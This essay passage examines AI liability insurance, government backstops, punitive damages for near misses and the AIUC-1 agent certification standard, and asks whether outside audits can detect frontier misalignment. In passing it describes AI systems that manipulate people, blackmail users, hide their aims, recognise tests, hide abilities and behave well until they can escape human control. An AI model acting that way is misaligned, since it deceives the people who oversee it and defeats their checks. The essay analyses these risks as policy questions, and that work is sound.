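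Governments would therefore have to provide most of the money for a societal-scale disaster. The September 11, 2001 attacks show why they might prefer to plan ahead. After $32.5 billion in losses, insurers restricted terrorism cover or stopped selling it, which delayed construction projects and grounded flights until the government intervened. Trout and colleagues fear that insurers could withdraw in the same way after an AI disaster, and that the resulting slowdown could cost far more than the disaster itself.

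A backstop creates its own moral hazard. Trout and colleagues describe the later terrorism program as a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it encouraged risk-taking. They prefer the nuclear model, where the industry pays first. Allen agrees, but warns that AI is harder to fit into such a scheme. Reactors are at known sites and an accident happens at one plant, while a faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of companies, and someone would have to decide which losses the scheme covered.

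Vague wording could delay payment for years. After the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion of losses. They settled in January 2024. Allen wants Congress to define an AI catastrophe in advance, but to wait for better data on AI losses before setting the size of the backstop.

### What a cap leaves out of the price

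Dividing up the cost of a disaster also weakens the incentive to prevent it. Suppose a frontier model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion loss. The expected loss is $1 billion a year. If private insurance covers only the first $25 billion, the insurers' expected loss is $25 million a year, so their premium reflects 2.5% of the total expected loss.

Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million a year and would halve the chance of the disaster. It would reduce society's expected losses by $500 million a year but insurers' by only $12.5 million, so insurers would have no financial reason to insist on it.

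The margin that insurers add to the expected loss increases what a developer saves by reducing the danger, but not enough to cover the cost of the safeguard. At the prices Reti and Weil assume, five to seven times the expected loss, $25 billion of cover would cost $125 million to $175 million a year, so halving the danger would save the developer at most $87.5 million.

A government could charge developers for the backstop, as Trout and colleagues suggest. A full charge would restore the missing incentive, but the government would itself have to estimate the chance of the disaster and, in this example, price 97.5% of the risk. Kvist wants insurance partly because he doubts that governments can keep up with such risks.

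A mutual might require the safeguard anyway to protect the industry's reputation. Trout also argues that insurers facing catastrophic losses have good reason to study the danger and monitor developers, even though pooling works poorly for such losses. Both points are reasonable, but a cap still limits how much insurers can lose, and therefore how much it is worth their spending to prevent a disaster many times larger than the cap.

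### Whether the same safeguards prevent extinction

The best reply to this arithmetic is that a safeguard may prevent more than one kind of disaster. Suppose the $100 million safeguard also halves a 1 in 50 yearly chance of a $10 billion accident. That accident has an expected cost of $200 million a year, so insurers would save another $100 million, for a total of $112.5 million. They would now want the safeguard, and society would get most of the protection against the trillion-dollar disaster as a by-product.

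Extinction adds nothing to an insurer's expected claims, so any protection against it has to be a by-product of guarding against losses that do. This seems plausible in some cases. Strong security could stop criminals from stealing a model to commit fraud, and also stop someone who wanted it to help make a biological weapon. Insurers would have a reason to demand that security even if they ignored the risk of a biological weapon.

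The reply is much weaker for a system that hides its aims, because fixing the failures that insurers can see might not remove the most important one. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, imagines an AI system that manipulates people into joining a clinical trial, where some of them suffer terrible side effects. The harm reveals the problem, and the developer can shut the system down or correct it. A more capable system might behave well until it had a chance to escape human control. Until then it would generate no claims, and an insurer might even charge less for it because of its good record.

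Criminal misuse of AI is a further problem, which Trout and colleagues concede insurers will always struggle to control or price. They reasonably claim only that covering risks correlated with extinction "may help control them". Reti and Weil are more confident that their bonds would make extinction less likely. Neither group estimates how many of the safeguards insurers would require would also work against an extinction-level threat, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

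### Charging developers for near misses

Weil, a law professor who co-wrote the July report, proposes a different way to make developers take uninsurable risks into account. Courts would award punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have become an uninsurable catastrophe. In the clinical trial case, the developer would compensate the injured patients and also pay for the larger risk that the incident revealed. Weil would hold developers liable even if they had followed best practice, because he thinks current best practice may not be good enough.

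This is an advantage over capped insurance, because the developer pays for the risk before a catastrophe happens. Weil opposes a cap on AI liability like the Price-Anderson Act's for the same reason. He argues that a cap makes sense if liability is meant to compensate victims, but not if it is meant to prevent catastrophes.

Weil's proposal depends on how often near misses occur. If there are 1,000 for every $1 trillion catastrophe, courts could charge $1 billion for each, and a large developer might be able to pay. If there are only ten, courts would have to charge $100 billion for each, four times the $25 billion of cover in the earlier example. Weil accepts that punitive damages would probably fail to deter the most extreme risks if near misses were that rare.

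The method cannot fully cover extinction, even in the favorable case. If each of 8 billion lives is valued at $10 million, the loss is $80,000 trillion. Spreading that over 1,000 near misses would make each award $80 trillion, which no company could pay. Smaller awards could still encourage caution, but they wouldn't reflect the full danger. A deceptive system might also produce no near misses.

Punitive damages could also make insurance harder to buy. Trout and colleagues note that limiting them would make liability more insurable, but Weil wants to expand them. Courts would need to estimate how close an incident came to disaster, which is at least as hard as the pricing problem insurers already face. If near misses are rare, Weil would consider requiring developers to get government approval, much as drug companies do for new medicines.

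## What AIUC's certificates show, and whether they reach frontier alignment

AIUC's influence on safety currently comes mainly through its certificates, so it matters what a company has to do to earn one. In July 2026 AIUC sent the text of its standard to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The text, which accompanies AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, contains 51 requirements in six areas:

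| Area | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another |
| Security | 10 | Detect and respond to hostile inputs |
| Safety | 12 | Prevent harmful or off-topic answers |
| Reliability | 4 | Stop the agent from using tools without authority |
| Accountability | 15 | Write a plan for what to do when the agent fails |
| Society | 2 | Guard against help with cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction |

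Under each requirement, AIUC lists controls that a company should have and others that it may add. For example, to stop an agent from making unauthorized payments, a company should restrict the agent's tools, cap its transactions and log its actions, but having a person approve sensitive steps is optional. Some whole requirements are also optional, including the ones for sending high-risk outputs to a human reviewer and for letting users pause or stop the agent. Two certified agents can therefore differ in safeguards that matter a lot when something goes wrong.

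The audit Kvist described on The Cognitive Revolution starts from a database of real incidents, such as Air Canada's chatbot inventing a refund policy, and of laboratory findings, such as chatbots trying to blackmail users. The auditors read the company's policies, look into its code, and then attack the agent to test the safeguards. Outside firms accredited by AIUC assess the controls, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. The certificate lasts a year, and AIUC repeats the tests at least every three months. This process is much more demanding than the questionnaires most early cyber insurers relied on.

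Kvist said that the standard doesn't exactly specify what companies should do, and that a lot of it concerns disclosure, because a hospital and a retailer can tolerate different risks. The published requirements and controls set no maximum failure rate. The certificate alone doesn't show how often an agent fails, so a buyer who wants to know has to read the audit report.

### Reading too much into a pass

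Certificates can lead to safety-washing, or presenting a product as safer than the evidence shows. The audit firm BSI, on its page *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, advertises the certificate as helping companies show that their agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough for real-world enterprise deployment". AIUC was more careful in its consultation response to the Financial Stability Board, which buyers are far less likely to see than the advertisement. It wrote that certification ordinarily shows conformity with specified criteria and should not imply a guarantee of safety. It also disclosed its commercial interest and warned that dependence on a few testing firms could create false confidence.

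Detailed criticism of AIUC-1 is still scarce. *Can Insurance Help AI Startups Grow?* (Konrad, 2025) found startup founders divided when AIUC launched, with some complaining that they would have to pay for a "new racket". arc42's *AIUC-1*, a short entry on a software quality site, calls it an attempt at a standard and notes that a single small company is behind it. The most substantial critique comes from the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser.

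In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser objects that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent, tools and data the audit covers. A company could certify a simple customer-service bot and mention the certificate while selling a much riskier coding agent. AIUC could easily add a definition, because it proposed one to the Financial Stability Board, but the vendor would still choose which product to submit. Zeltser sensibly advises buyers to check which agent and model version the auditors examined, and to ask for the latest quarterly results.

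A vendor can replace the model inside an agent at any time. AIUC told the Board that such a change should prompt a reassessment of the controls it affects, and AIUC-1 requires the vendor to test major changes itself before releasing them. But if the vendor switches models the day after a quarterly test, customers could use the new model for almost three months before AIUC's next scheduled test.

Zeltser also warns that documents alone can satisfy the requirements on safety and society. This seems too harsh for safety, at least for the July 2026 text, which requires outside tests for harmful answers, off-topic answers and risks specific to the customer. It is fair for the two requirements on society, because the main evidence for both is the results of tests by the developer of the underlying model. A vendor that builds on another company's model can meet the requirement on chemical, biological,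 radiological and nuclear misuse by showing what that company found. Adding its own monitoring is optional.

Even good tests soon become outdated when attackers adapt. Nathan Labenz, an AIUC investor who interviewed Kvist and Dattani, brought up a paper called *The Attacker Moves Second*. By his account, the paper found that human attackers eventually got past every defense studied, including defenses that had stopped a fixed set of attacks. The sharp drops in failure rates that Kvist reports may therefore show mainly that agents have learned to resist the attacks AIUC tried.

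Kvist accepted that testing has no neat stopping point. Every system can be breached with enough effort, he said, so AIUC adds newly discovered attacks each quarter, and the market determines how much assurance is worth paying for. Cybersecurity firms work in much the same way, and their tests are still considered worthwhile. But if customers decide how much testing to buy, they will buy the most for harms they expect to suffer themselves. Kvist said that societal harms were the most contentious part of the standard, partly because a company deploying an agent may not have them "top of mind".

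### Who pays, and who bears the loss

The company that builds the agent pays for the certificate. Kvist agreed that the price runs from five figures to six, depending on the product's size and risks. AIUC also helps some clients repair their agents. Dattani recalled a customer with two or three employees who needed hands-on help to put the required safeguards in place. That probably made the agent safer, but it also meant AIUC was testing work it had helped to do.

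Kvist named the customer-service company Intercom as a contributor to AIUC-1, and Intercom now says it is one of the first companies to meet the standard. Vendors choose their own auditors, and several firms want the work, including Sensiba, which has announced provisional accreditation. Zeltser worries that auditors competing for repeat business will promise clients a quick and easy process, as some have done with older security certificates. He also cites Zack Korman, who argues that AIUC has conflicts of interest at every step because it writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance.

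AIUC is easily compared to the credit rating agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond issuers paid agencies to rate their bonds and could switch to a more generous agency. Many highly rated bonds then failed. Kvist answers that Moody's had nothing directly at stake except trust, whereas AIUC's insurance business gives it a financial reason to be strict.

Dattani said AIUC would become a managing general agent, a firm that selects and prices risks for insurers who supply the capital. The insurers would tie AIUC's pay to their profit on the policies, so if claims were high, it would earn much less or nothing. Kvist added that the insurers would also stop working with AIUC, and it would go out of business.

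This improves on the rating agencies' position, but only for agents insured through AIUC. AIUC was already certifying companies when Dattani described the arrangement as something it would set up, and ElevenLabs's policy, the first based on AIUC-1, came later. Dattani also doesn't expect every certified product to be insured. He thinks almost every valuable use of AI needs outside testing, but that lower-risk products may not need insurance. If an uninsured product fails, AIUC's reputation may suffer, as Moody's could, but AIUC loses no share of an insurer's profit.

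For insured agents, the strength of the incentive depends on figures that Dattani didn't give. Suppose AIUC arranges 100 policies, each with a $50 million limit and a yearly premium of $750,000, and earns 10% of the premiums, or $7.5 million, in a good year. Now suppose a weak agent applies. The certification fee is $100,000, and approving the agent adds a 1% chance of a $50 million claim that would wipe out AIUC's profit-based pay for the year. Approval would cost the insurers $500,000 in expected claims, but would cost AIUC only $75,000 in expected pay. After collecting the fee, AIUC would gain $25,000 on average, even before counting its pay on the new policy.

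If the claim also led the insurers to drop AIUC, and AIUC lost five years of such pay, its expected cost would rise to $375,000 and it should turn the agent down. So Kvist's argument works best if insurers watch AIUC closely and are willing to drop it. They have good reason to, because most of the money at risk is theirs. If the agent were uninsured, AIUC would keep the whole $100,000 and risk only its reputation.

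A simple remedy would be for insurers to commission and pay for the tests. AIUC could also publish the share of certified agents that are insured and the share of its income that depends on claims. Buyers could then judge how much AIUC stands to lose when it is wrong.

### Letting developers choose their verifiers

These incentives matter more because several American lawmakers want to give private verifiers an official role. Under most of the proposals, the government would license "independent verification organizations", and AI developers would hire one to check their safety practices. In AI Frontiers in July 2026, Weil described a House bill that would require the largest developers to hire one. Connecticut has created a pilot program with up to five such organizations. California's SB 813, which failed, would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met an approved private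 standard. Dattani also opposed that kind of protection, arguing that companies that create risks should have to answer for them.

Weil argues that a verifier chosen and paid by a developer will tend to be lenient. Supporters reply that the government could revoke a lax verifier's license. But officials would need enough expertise to evaluate the verifier's technical judgments, and a main reason for using private verifiers was that the government lacked that expertise.

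He would make developers buy liability insurance instead. The insurer could hire the same experts or pay an outside firm to evaluate the developer, but the evaluators would work for someone who loses money if they are wrong. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay claims. A policy would cover all of the developer's operations, and the insurer would reassess the risk when the developer made a major change, such as training a new frontier model or releasing a model's weights.

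Weil's essay supports Kvist on the value of insurance but casts doubt on how AIUC charges for its certificates. His account of Underwriters Laboratories is more favorable to AIUC. Manufacturers, rather than insurers, now pay for the laboratory's tests. Weil thinks this still works because people who buy a lamp are usually the ones it might injure, so they insist on a trustworthy mark.

The same reasoning applies fairly well to much of AIUC's business. A bank that buys a customer-service agent could lose money and customers if the agent leaks data, so it has good reason to reject a worthless certificate. But if a criminal uses a certified agent to attack a hospital, the hospital and its patients will have had no say in which agent the criminal used or how strictly AIUC tested it. The two requirements on society cover this kind of harm to strangers, and they depend most on the model developer's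 own results.

### From business agents to frontier models

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend, including when nobody is checking. AIUC began with companies that build products on other companies' models. Kvist says these companies make more specific promises than model developers do, for instance that an agent will resolve a certain share of customer requests. Dattani adds that they often can't afford to guarantee those promises themselves.

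AIUC-1 mostly takes the underlying model as given. Companies must look into their model supplier, but the suggested checks concern data handling, security and legal compliance. The tests for harmful outputs include deception. Catching a chatbot that misleads a customer is useful, but much easier than discovering that a model has hidden its aims from the people who trained it. AIUC itself wrote that testing a model can't establish whether a particular product is under adequate control. Likewise, a booking agent's good behavior is weak evidence of how its model would act with more freedom and more powerful tools.

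A deceptive model may cause no insurance claims until it is too late. AIUC can partly address this problem because its auditors don't have to wait for a loss. Their database already includes experiments in which models behaved badly without hurting anyone. Dattani says the same approach could extend to model developers, with auditors reading a developer's policies on safety testing and verifying that it follows them. To be of much use for alignment, the auditors would also have to test whether a model hides abilities or behaves better when it recognizes a test.

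Kvist describes the planned move from small losses to huge ones as a ladder. AIUC would start with agents because they have many small failures, which give insurers data and confidence. This is a sensible way to build an insurance business but a less reliable way to learn about misalignment. In Kvist's own comparison, a very intelligent chief executive no longer makes basic errors of logic but can commit fraud on the scale of Enron. If AI failures change in the same way, insurers who have handled thousands of claims over mistaken refunds will have learned little about a capable model that deliberately conceals what it is doing.

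The July 2026 report that Kvist co-wrote is more cautious about the most severe risks. Trout and colleagues place loss of control over AI among the risks that will need purpose-built institutions, such as the proposed mutual for frontier developers. AIUC's present business could still help train auditors and make outside testing routine, but the report doesn't suggest that ordinary policies will cover loss of control.

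In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024), like Trout, expects developers to underfund research that also helps their rivals, and warns that liability alone can't solve this separate problem. Suppose a research project costs $50 million and would reduce expected legal costs by $20 million at each of five developers. It would save them $100 million in total, but no developer would pay for it alone to save $20 million. Making developers fully liable for their own harms doesn't change this, because the other $80 million in savings still goes to their rivals.

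An insurer that fully covered all five developers would save the whole $100 million and could justify the project. If five insurers each covered one developer, the problem would return. This favors a single mutual over a competitive insurance market, at least for research. Weil suggests prizes, public subsidies and philanthropy, which don't depend on developers buying insurance.

### What outside assessors can see

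METR, where Dattani used to work, has already tried to assess frontier developers from outside. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot study of misalignment risks from the AI agents that developers use internally, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Frontier developers will evidently accept some outside scrutiny without an insurer demanding it.

Frontier alignment is difficult to assess. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to the company was very unlikely. But it also acknowledged that models might recognize tests more often than Anthropic believed.

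Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's response in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

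They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither, and they changed none of their conclusions while the company reviewed it. METR got much more access for a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but says it is plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

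An insurer could improve on this by refusing cover unless the developer gave its assessors full access. The threat would work only on a developer that needed the cover, which is another argument for making insurance compulsory. Confidentiality would remain a problem, since the insurer might see evidence that the public could not, and outsiders would then have to trust a judgment they could not check.

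More access also might not give insurers a number they could use to set a premium. METR's reviewers relied largely on the models being too limited to cause a catastrophe, and that reassurance will weaken as models improve. Weil concedes in AI Frontiers that for the most extreme risks, an insurer would have no more at stake than a paid auditor. He therefore proposes requiring insurers to disclose their risk assessments, holding them liable for false ones, and keeping public oversight of the dangers that premiums don't reflect.
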